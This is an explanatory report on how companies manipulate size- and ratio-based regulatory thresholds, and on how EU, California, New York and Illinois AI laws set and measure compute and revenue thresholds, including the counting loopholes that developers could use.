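Among companies close enough to the thresholds to respond, the program raised reported research spending in 2011 by 25 percent for large companies, 17 percent for medium ones and 10 percent for small ones. Many companies near the line did not respond. The program also required a certain share of graduates among the staff and of high-tech products in sales, and companies had to apply and undergo an audit.

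To detect relabeling, the researchers used the fact that Chinese accounting treats research as part of administrative expenses. If a company moves office costs into research, its other administrative expenses should fall by the same amount. These expenses dropped abruptly at each threshold. For large companies the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of their 3 percent threshold. For medium and small companies it was 1.3 and 1.4 percent, respectively.

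Chen and colleagues fitted a model of companies' choices to the data for large companies and estimate that relabeling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research spending on average. The share ranged from about 4 percent at companies that relabeled little to 42 percent at those that relabeled a lot. The median company that responded also increased its real research by 16 percent.

The 24 percent is a share of all the research these companies reported, so relabeling made up a much larger share of the *increase*. Suppose a company reports research worth 3 percent of sales, of which 24 percent is relabeled. Its real research is then about 2.3 percent of sales. If the program raised real research by 16 percent, the company would have spent just under 2 percent of sales without the program. Reported research is therefore higher by about 1 percent of sales, and relabeling accounts for around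 70 percent of that increase. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it suggests that most of the extra research a typical company reported was relabeled spending.

The drop in other expenses might have innocent causes. Some companies may have cut office costs to pay for research, or may have started to record research they had overlooked. When the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop was real, their other estimates hardly changed, but the tax records don't show how much of the drop was innocent.

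Companies could also have reached the required share by understating their sales, but the researchers found no sign that they did. Companies also did not overstate their sales to get into a larger size group with a lower threshold. China's value-added tax probably explains much of this, because the authorities hold invoices from a company's trading partners. Managers may also have been reluctant to report lower sales because their superiors judged their performance by sales.

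### Forty-nine employees in France

French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, share profits with their workers and meet extra accounting requirements. Far more companies report 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns, and the number of companies stays lower than expected at larger sizes.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, took this pattern as evidence that productive firms were staying small. Using data for 1995 to 2007 and a model in which better managers run larger firms, they estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP if wages could not fully adjust, and at 0.9 percent if wages could. Much of the difference comes from unemployment, because when wages can't fully adjust, some of the workers these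 firms don't hire find no other job.

But the headcount in a tax return is the employer's own figure. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared it with a headcount reconstructed from individual workers' social security records. They found the peak at 49 in the employers' declarations but not in the social security data, and concluded that a large proportion of employers manipulate the size they declare.

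Honest differences in counting don't explain why so many firms report exactly 49 employees. Employers can reach different numbers depending on how they count part-time workers and whether they use the average over the year or the headcount in December, but those differences should put firms on both sides of the line. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) also found that whether a company had the required workers' representation or profit sharing depended on the number it declared, not on its actual workforce. A company with 55 employees that declares 49 can therefore expect to be treated as if it had 49.

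This changes who loses from the threshold. If a firm really stops at 49 employees, the economy loses jobs and output. If it hires 55 and declares 49, the jobs exist, but the workers go without a works council and a share of the profits. If many firms underreported in this way, the estimate of 3.4 percent of GDP is probably too high, because it treats them as smaller than they were. The policy brief warns against taking such estimates at face value for this reason. The rules may still have affected hiring, since some firms could have stopped at 49 without forming a visible peak in the social security data.

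### The $75 million test

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires American public companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check them. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with a public float below $75 million. Companies measure their public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders, once a year on the last business day of their second fiscal quarter.

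A company with 10 million shares held by outsiders at $7.70 each has a float of $77 million. If insiders buy 300,000 of those shares, the float falls to $74.7 million. If the company instead announces bad news shortly before the test date and the share price drops to $7.40, the float falls to $74 million. Such a company had good reason not to cross the line even once, because a rule adopted in December 2005 let it leave the stricter category only if its float fell below $50 million.

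Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared companies that had a reason to stay below $75 million with similar companies that did not. The first group invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings. Giving up an investment affects a company's business for years, while releasing bad news in June instead of August may affect little beyond the share price on the test date.

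In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) measured what compliance cost companies just above the line. Some companies had deliberately moved below it, so a direct comparison of the two sides would have been misleading. Iliev instead predicted each company's side from its float in 2002, before companies knew how much the line would matter. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees in 2004. It also led companies to report earnings more conservatively, which may have helped investors, but on balance the requirement lowered the market value of small companies.

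### Banks on December 31

Regulators require the world's most systemically important banks to fund themselves with extra capital to absorb losses. They score each bank on thirteen indicators of its size and importance, and the score puts it in a bucket with a fixed surcharge. Moving up a bucket raises the requirement by 0.5 to 1 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets. For a bank with €800 billion of such assets, the smaller step means another €4 billion of capital. Most of the indicators measure the bank's position at the end of the year, so a bank near the line between two buckets can shrink in December to stay in the lower one, then grow again in January.

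Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, found that these banks reduce a range of activities at year-end and get lower surcharges as a result. The reductions were larger at banks with more to gain and at banks that could adjust their balance sheets more easily. But December is a quiet month in many markets, and other rules and taxes also use year-end figures, so the surcharge may not have caused the reductions.

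Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) addressed this problem in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, using quarterly data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks close to a bucket's edge with banks further away, before and after the surcharge took effect in 2016. The holiday lull would affect both groups, but only banks near an edge could gain much by shrinking a little. The two groups behaved similarly before 2016, but afterward the banks near an edge cut their derivatives much more sharply at year-end.

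The researchers attribute a fall of about €30 trillion in privately traded derivatives to the surcharge. That is around 5 percent of the world total and half of the overall drop at year-end. The €30 trillion is the face value used to calculate payments on the contracts, so the amount the banks could have lost was far smaller. The size of the response is still striking, because this indicator makes up less than 7 percent of a bank's score. The results for repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds, also suggested a fall but were less reliable.

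These adjustments can also change which banks face a surcharge at all. Garcia and colleagues, cited by Naylor and colleagues, estimate that year-end reductions lowered the requirements of up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and that three of them avoided the list.

The Financial Services Forum, the trade group for the largest American banks, disputes some of this. Its *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* argues that US data from 2018 to 2023 show no clear case of systematic window dressing, and that the same economic forces may affect banks with and without a surcharge. The forum's members would benefit from this conclusion, but the argument is a reasonable objection to a simple count of year-end declines. It is weaker against the comparison by Naylor and colleagues, whose data also start before the surcharge did. But their estimate is for banks worldwide, and American banks may have reacted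 less than the rest.

### Why some firms change their conduct and others change the label

| Rule | What the firm can change most easily | Record held by someone else | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil tiers | The class on a certificate | Earlier certificates in the chain | Relabeling, and some changes in drilling |
| Chinese research tax cut | The split between office costs and research | Invoices for sales, but not for this split | More research, and a lot of relabeling |
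| French 50-employee rules | The declared headcount | Social security records | Under-reporting |
| US public-float test | Payouts, share ownership, the timing of news | Share prices | Real changes, some of them brief |
| Bank surcharge | Positions held on December 31 | Contracts with other banks and clients | Real but temporary cuts |

Firms mostly relabeled activity when nobody else had a record of it. The Chinese case is the best evidence, because the same companies reported both parts of the ratio, research spending and sales, to the same tax office. They manipulated research spending, which depended on their own bookkeeping, but not sales, which appeared on other companies' invoices. A float or a derivatives position is also hard to fake, because there is a market price or another party to the contract, and in those cases firms changed the float or the position itself.

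How long the change lasted depended on the period the test covered. A bank that needs a low figure only on one day at year-end can restore its positions in January, while a Chinese company had to keep up its research spending for three years to qualify. Naylor and colleagues cite a comparison of banks under another rule, the leverage ratio, which limits a bank's total exposures relative to its capital. EU banks, which could calculate the ratio from their quarter-end positions, withdrew from repo markets on those dates significantly more than banks in countries that required daily averages.

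A second record helps only if officials use it. French social security data could have exposed many of the firms that declared 49 employees, but according to the policy brief, the authorities lacked the means to monitor the firms adequately. In the oil market, the records were scattered among hundreds of resellers, and the controls had often ended by the time auditors pieced the records together.

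## Which thresholds do AI laws use, and who measures them?

Most AI laws rely mainly on a model's training compute, which the developer counts, whereas French officials could check an employer's headcount against social security records. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted a compute threshold, and the three states combine it with a revenue threshold for the developer. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

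| Law | Quantity | Line | Period measured | Who reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | All of the model's training | Developer notifies the European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Training compute; revenue with affiliates | 10^26 operations; $500 million | All of the model's training; preceding calendar year | Developer decides whether it is covered and files neither figure | $1 million per violation |
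| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Large developer files a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Large developer files a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |

California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

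### The EU's presumption

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". These capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them once its total training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the unofficial copy on ai-act-law.eu.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Suppose a developer plans a 100-day training run that uses 2 × 10^23 operations a day. The run will cross the 10^25 threshold on day 50, but the developer knows this from the start, so the notice is due by day 14. If the developer had planned a 45-day run and decided on day 40 to extend it to 100, the notice would be due by day 54. The deadline therefore depends partly on the developer's plans, which outsiders can't easily see.

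According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the developer's notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The developer can use the same notice to argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

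A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the presumption, but the Commission can still designate its model. This makes stopping just short less attractive than under a fixed threshold, provided the Commission knows enough about the model to act. A developer just above the threshold has a lawful alternative to hiding its compute, because it can try to show that the model is harmless.

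The fines are large enough to matter to big companies. As adopted in 2024, Article 101 of the Act caps them at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

### California's two thresholds

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU figure, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's presumption but outside California's definition. A large frontier developer must also have had gross revenue above $500 million in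 the preceding calendar year, counting its affiliates.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments for each new model, and must send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

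The revenue threshold affects penalties as well as duties, because California's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A developer with revenue of $400 million must report a serious incident, but the penalty clause does not cover it if it fails to do so. The New York and Illinois penalty clauses have the same limit.

### How California's thresholds changed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The legislature tried to carry out the report's recommendations in SB 53. Until July 2025, the bill defined a "large developer" by compute alone, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

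That month, a legislative committee proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists an increase in the threshold to $500 million among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Two industry groups still opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and others had opposed it unless amended. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported it.

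The July version would have required large developers to report on each new foundation model, whatever its size. The final law kept the compute threshold at 10^26 but requires reports only on models above it, which exempts large developers' smaller models.

At least one change widened the bill. Under the July amendments, a startup that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but earned only $50 million would have had no duties. The final law treats such a startup as a frontier developer, so it must publish the short report and disclose incidents, though it faces no civil penalty if it doesn't.

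The legislature set the revenue thresholds according to which developers could afford the paperwork. That is a reasonable aim, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A model trained by a company with sales of $450 million can do as much harm as an identical one from a company with $550 million. A revenue threshold also gives a developer near it a reason, unrelated to safety, to care about its sales figures.

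### New York removes its cost test

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. She had agreed with legislators to amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments aligned New York's definitions with California's.

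The original RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under a cost test, the amount of compute a developer can use without being covered rises as computing gets cheaper. If $1 buys 10^18 operations, a training run must use more than 10^26 operations to cost over $100 million. If the price then halves, it must use more than 2 × 10^26. The amended law has no cost test, so its compute threshold doesn't change as prices fall.

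Replacing the cost test with a revenue test also changed which developers have the main duties. The original act would have covered a startup that spends $300 million on a very large training run but earns $200 million a year. The amended act treats that startup only as a frontier developer, with light duties and no civil penalty. The original act would not have covered an established company that trains a model of the same size for $60 million, but that company now has the full duties if its revenue is above $500 million.

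The original act also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a more capable one. The amended definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not mention distillation and counts only the compute used for the original training and the developer's later modifications. The act exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

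New York kept some provisions that are stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeated violation can carry a $3 million penalty.

Illinois copied the same two thresholds in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Large frontier developers must publish their risk plans and hire independent auditors from 2028, according to the National Law Review.

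### What happens if a developer leaves itself out

California does not require a developer to file its training compute or revenue with anyone. A developer that believes its revenue was $490 million doesn't publish a risk plan, and the state may never learn that it made the calculation. *The California Report* had warned against this kind of arrangement.

The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about how a large developer follows its own plan. The ban doesn't cover false statements about revenue, so the state would have to show that the developer was above both thresholds and had failed to publish the required documents.

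New York and Illinois come closer to a check. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement that names its main owners, offices and contacts. Neither state specifically requires the statement to include compute or revenue, but officials can require additional information and could presumably ask for both.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the state to publish a list of the developers that have filed. A competitor or a journalist could then notice a missing name. Both states divide their administrative costs among the large frontier developers, which gives competitors a small financial reason to look. If five developers share costs of $10 million equally, each pays $2 million, but if one stays off the list, the other four pay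 $2.5 million each.

Developers that wrongly exempt themselves face modest penalties. Suppose a developer wrongly treats itself as below the revenue threshold for a year in which it releases two frontier models. It fails to publish a risk plan, leaves the risk summaries out of two reports, and misses four quarterly summaries on internal use. If a court counted these as seven violations, the maximum penalty would be $7 million in California and $19 million in New York, made up of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other six.

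California's maximum penalty is less than 1.4 percent of the developer's revenue, which is above $500 million. If the state has a one-in-ten chance of detecting a violation, the expected penalty is at most $700,000. A developer that would spend more than that on the full duties has a financial incentive to underestimate its own size. If it believes in good faith that it is exempt, it has little reason to check.

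The best-known developers are unlikely to try this, because the press follows their revenue closely and customers would notice if they stopped publishing safety documents. SB 53 also protects employees who work on safety incidents when they report violations, though they may not know the company's revenue. The arrangement is weakest for little-known private companies near a threshold, because few outsiders can see their sales or computing.

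### Who can move the thresholds

An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from January 2027. Extending the definition to less well-resourced developers, or to those far behind the frontier, would still have required a new law. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology only sends the legislature recommended changes each year, with the first due by January 1, 2027.

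The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training whether a rule will cover them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These considerations can conflict, because a developer knows its planned compute early but outsiders can't easily check it.

New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. But the legislature wrote both thresholds into the statute, so it would probably have to pass another act to change them. From 2028, the office that administers the law will publish annual reports, in which it can recommend amendments.

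The EU has the most flexible arrangement on paper. The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute. But more efficient hardware makes compute cheaper, so many more developers can exceed 10^25, and the threshold may need to rise if the rules are meant only for the most advanced models.

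Whether a threshold should stay fixed or rise as models grow depends on its purpose. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was dangerous enough to regulate in 2023, it does not become safer because other developers have since built larger ones. Society may have better defenses by then, but that has to be shown separately. If the purpose is to study the newest capabilities, and dozens of ordinary models exceed the threshold, officials will spend time on models they already understand.

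The Commission's power to move the compute threshold quickly shortens the measurement lag only if officials use it, and the Commission has moved slowly. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, with the rules becoming enforceable in August.

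### Proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in July 2026. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a competing bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers.

The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework would apply to developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would cover a startup with $100 million in revenue and a $1.5 billion research budget, which the state laws exempt from their main duties.

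Counting only revenue from AI has the opposite effect on diversified companies. A company with $50 billion in total sales, including $200 million from AI, is well above the states' revenue threshold. But even if it spends $600 million on AI research, it is below both of the framework's financial thresholds. The narrower measure also gives companies a new way to reclassify revenue. If a company adds an AI assistant to a $30 office software subscription, somebody has to decide how much of the $30 is AI revenue, and the company will usually make the first estimate.

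A second threshold in the draft bill limits when the government can block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

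The draft's figures resemble those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, which determ ​ine which risks a large developer has to plan for. The draft instead uses them to set what the government has to prove before it can act. Because no damage may have occurred by then, officials would have to forecast the harm, probably relying heavily on tests by the developer or by evaluators it pays.

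Shakeel Hashim argued in the publication Transformer that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it made models much harder to block and set no standards for the evaluators. A high bar for blocking models protects developers from an official who wants to stop a model for political reasons, and going to court gives them a chance to respond. But the same bar applies when the danger is real and the evidence is incomplete.

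Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including parts of the California, New York and Illinois rules. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In early November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

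## Can developers stay below a compute threshold without building weaker models?

They can, to some extent. Simply training less makes a model weaker, but a developer can instead switch to methods that need less training compute, or move part of the work into activities the rule doesn't count. How much this helps depends on the counting rules, which differ between the EU and California.

### Estimating training compute

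A language model consists of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. It learns from text divided into tokens, each a word or part of a word. If P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, then for most models

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

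The amount of data therefore matters as much as the size of the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to several small models. One had 3.8 billion parameters and took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another had only 600 million parameters but took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

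The Commission used these examples to set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which it normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission then removed research-only models from its examples and raised the threshold tenfold.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it achieves. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, run for 30 days. If they achieve 40 percent of that speed, the total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If they achieve 38 percent, the total is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below it.

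The Commission accepts either method and asks that the estimate be accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's best judgment. A developer whose true figure is 1.2 × 10^25 could therefore estimate 9.5 × 10^24 and still be within the margin. It isn't allowed to pick the low figure on purpose, but an official would have trouble proving that it had.

*Training Compute Thresholds* argues that such details are not critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30 percent increase takes a little over two months. This is a good argument for a company whose next model will be several times larger anyway, but a weaker one for a developer that plans a single model near the threshold.

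### One model, five totals

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula. The developer then has a larger "teacher" model write another 1 trillion tokens of training text, known as synthetic data. If the teacher uses 1 trillion parameters for each token, writing the text takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the smaller model on it takes another 6 × 10^23.

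Developers often discard much of the text a teacher model generates. If this teacher generated 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best 1 trillion, generating the text alone took twice the EU threshold. Training the teacher, whoever did it, would have taken another 6 × 10^25 FLOP with 10 trillion training tokens.

| Activity added to the count | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training on the original 15 trillion tokens | 0.90 × 10^25 |
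| Training on 1 trillion synthetic tokens | 0.96 × 10^25 |
| Writing the synthetic tokens that the developer kept | 1.16 × 10^25 |
| Writing the 9 trillion tokens that it threw away | 2.96 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 8.96 × 10^25 |

The finished model is the same in every row, but the last total is ten times the first.

The Commission's count would be 2.96 × 10^25. The Commission generally wants developers to include all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, such as the compute used to generate private synthetic data, whether or not they kept the data, but they can leave out the compute used to train a teacher model.

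California's SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Fine-tuning is further training on selected data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The law doesn't mention generating synthetic data, so a developer could argue that its total is 0.96 × 10^25 operations.

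Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. In 2024, large AI companies set out their own rules for counting compute through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) criticizes these rules for leaving out the compute used to train the teacher, an omission it calls the "distillation loophole". The paper credits the Commission's draft with supporting the inclusion of that compute, so the final guidelines ended up closer to the industry's position on this point.

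| Activity | EU guidelines | California SB 53 | Proposal by Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted, unless it only reduces risks |
| Writing private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded text | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Training the teacher | Not counted | Not mentioned | Counted, unless the teacher was already free and open |
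| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned | Abandoned versions of the model counted, general research a gray area |

There are practical reasons to leave out the teacher's compute. If the teacher's 6 × 10^25 FLOP counted, every model that learned from it would be above the EU threshold, including a tiny one for a phone. Also, a developer that buys text from another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute went into that model. But the exclusion lets a developer get much of the benefit of a very large training run without adding it to the count.

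The EU rule also treats similar activities differently. A developer that copies a model's parameters and continues training has to count the compute used to produce them, but a developer that trains its own model to imitate the same model's answers does not. Compute spent on synthetic data doesn't count if the data is publicly accessible, since such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. If the developer in the example published its synthetic data, its total could fall to 0.96 × 10^25, but its competitors could then use the data too.

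*Training Compute Thresholds* recommends an even narrower count that covers only pre-training, the large first run that gives a model its general abilities. Its reasons in 2024 were that fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training and that developers repeat it too often to keep measuring. Heavy use of reinforcement learning weakens this argument. A developer that spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 4 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning would exceed the EU threshold under the Commission's count but not under the narrower one.

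### When a second company continues the work

If one company modifies another's model, the European Commission normally holds the modifier responsible only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become responsible only in exceptional circumstances. The rule protects the many small firms that adapt existing models, most of which use very little compute.

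It also leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the first company is below the threshold and the second has used less than a third of the original compute. Neither company seems to have the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model.

This is a version of the splitting described earlier. The Commission has partly anticipated it by counting any work done on the original developer's behalf toward that developer's total. Two companies would therefore be breaking the rule if they had a secret agreement, but not if they acted independently.

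### Getting more from less training

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to build a more capable model while using less compute that counts toward a threshold. It compares each with the wording of the AI Act, Biden's 2023 executive order and SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Fine-tuning was the simplest way to stay below a threshold without building a weaker model. Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later used another 4 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. Biden's order didn't specify whether to add the two together, so the developer could have argued that the model never crossed the order's threshold of 10^26. SB 1047 would apparently have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above its threshold. The AI Act and SB 53 both count fine-tuning, so this gap has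 largely closed.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggested counting fine-tuning only above 15 percent of the original compute, because a smaller addition makes no reliably detectable difference. They calculate that 14.4 percent more compute lowers a model's prediction error by about 2 percent. A developer therefore also loses little by stopping just below a threshold. If it planned to use 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP but stops just below 10^25, its model will be barely worse, and the EU's presumption will no longer apply.

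A developer can also add untrained parameters to a finished model and continue training. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, this reduced the compute needed for a given performance by 20 to 76 percent. With a 50 percent reduction, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch takes 8 × 10^24. The EU would count all of that compute, but the total would still be below the threshold.

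They estimate that distillation and similar methods can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. They propose either lowering the EU threshold to 10^24 FLOP for models made this way or regulating every model whose teacher was above the threshold.

The tenfold figure looks high as a general rule. It is based partly on student models that were several times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller student may also be less capable. In a comparison at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Reinforcement learning experiments did find roughly tenfold savings. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of this research was not designed to measure compute savings.

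A developer could also train a teacher above the threshold, keep it secret and sell only the student. In California this would work only partly, because SB 53 covers any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations, whether or not it released the model. The developer would have to report incidents, but wouldn't have to publish a report on a student below the threshold. EU duties apply to models on the market, but the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product, and it could argue that a secret teacher qualifies.

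The last gap Pistillo and Villalobos identify concerns inference, the computing a model does when it answers a request. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can improve performance as much as about a hundredfold increase in training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26.

Using far more compute per answer would be too expensive for most ordinary uses. If a normal answer costs a tenth of a cent, one with 1,000 times the compute costs a dollar, which is far too much for a free chatbot with millions of users but very little for somebody who wants one working cyberattack. Users can also decide to use more compute after a model's release, so a count made during training can't include it.

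The gains have limits. One common method is to generate many answers with the model and pick the best, which works well only if there is a good way to tell which is best. This is often possible in mathematics and programming, where Pistillo and Villalobos find that the gains continue furthest. In other areas, the gains usually level off.

### Seven proposals for a better count

Casper and colleagues wanted counting rules that are harder to game but don't discourage safety work. They propose that regulators should:

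1. Count everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, including data and teachers.
2. Leave out existing resources that are free and open to everyone.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which is enough to trigger the rule.
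7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

The exemption for open resources could let a developer publish a half-trained model, download it again and leave the compute used to train it out of the count. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest counting anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

The exemption for safety work gives developers a reason to label other work as safety work, much as the medical loss ratio encouraged insurers to count a nurse hotline as medical care. A developer can fairly exclude the compute it uses to filter child abuse images out of its data. But training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, and the developer decides whether to call that training safety work. Casper and colleagues would require a written justification that auditors can check, though they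 accept that there is often no clear line between making a model safer and making it more useful.

Separate thresholds for compute and cost make it harder for developers to avoid regulation by swapping one for the other. For example, paying people to write training text instead of generating it with a model saves a lot of compute but costs much more. New York's original RAISE Act applied only to models above both its compute and cost thresholds, so a developer could have escaped it by reducing either. If a law instead covers models above either threshold, a developer has to stay below both to escape it.

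Detailed reports would take time to prepare, and a leak could expose trade secrets. The people who write counting rules also have their own interests. The Frontier Model Forum represents companies that would have to do the counting, and Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. These interests may partly explain why they disagree about how much counting is practical.

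### Does compute still track risk?

*Training Compute Thresholds* defends compute as a measure of risk. It argues that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, which usually makes the model more capable, and that more capable models can usually do more harm. These relationships are inexact. Fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so two models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ greatly in capability.

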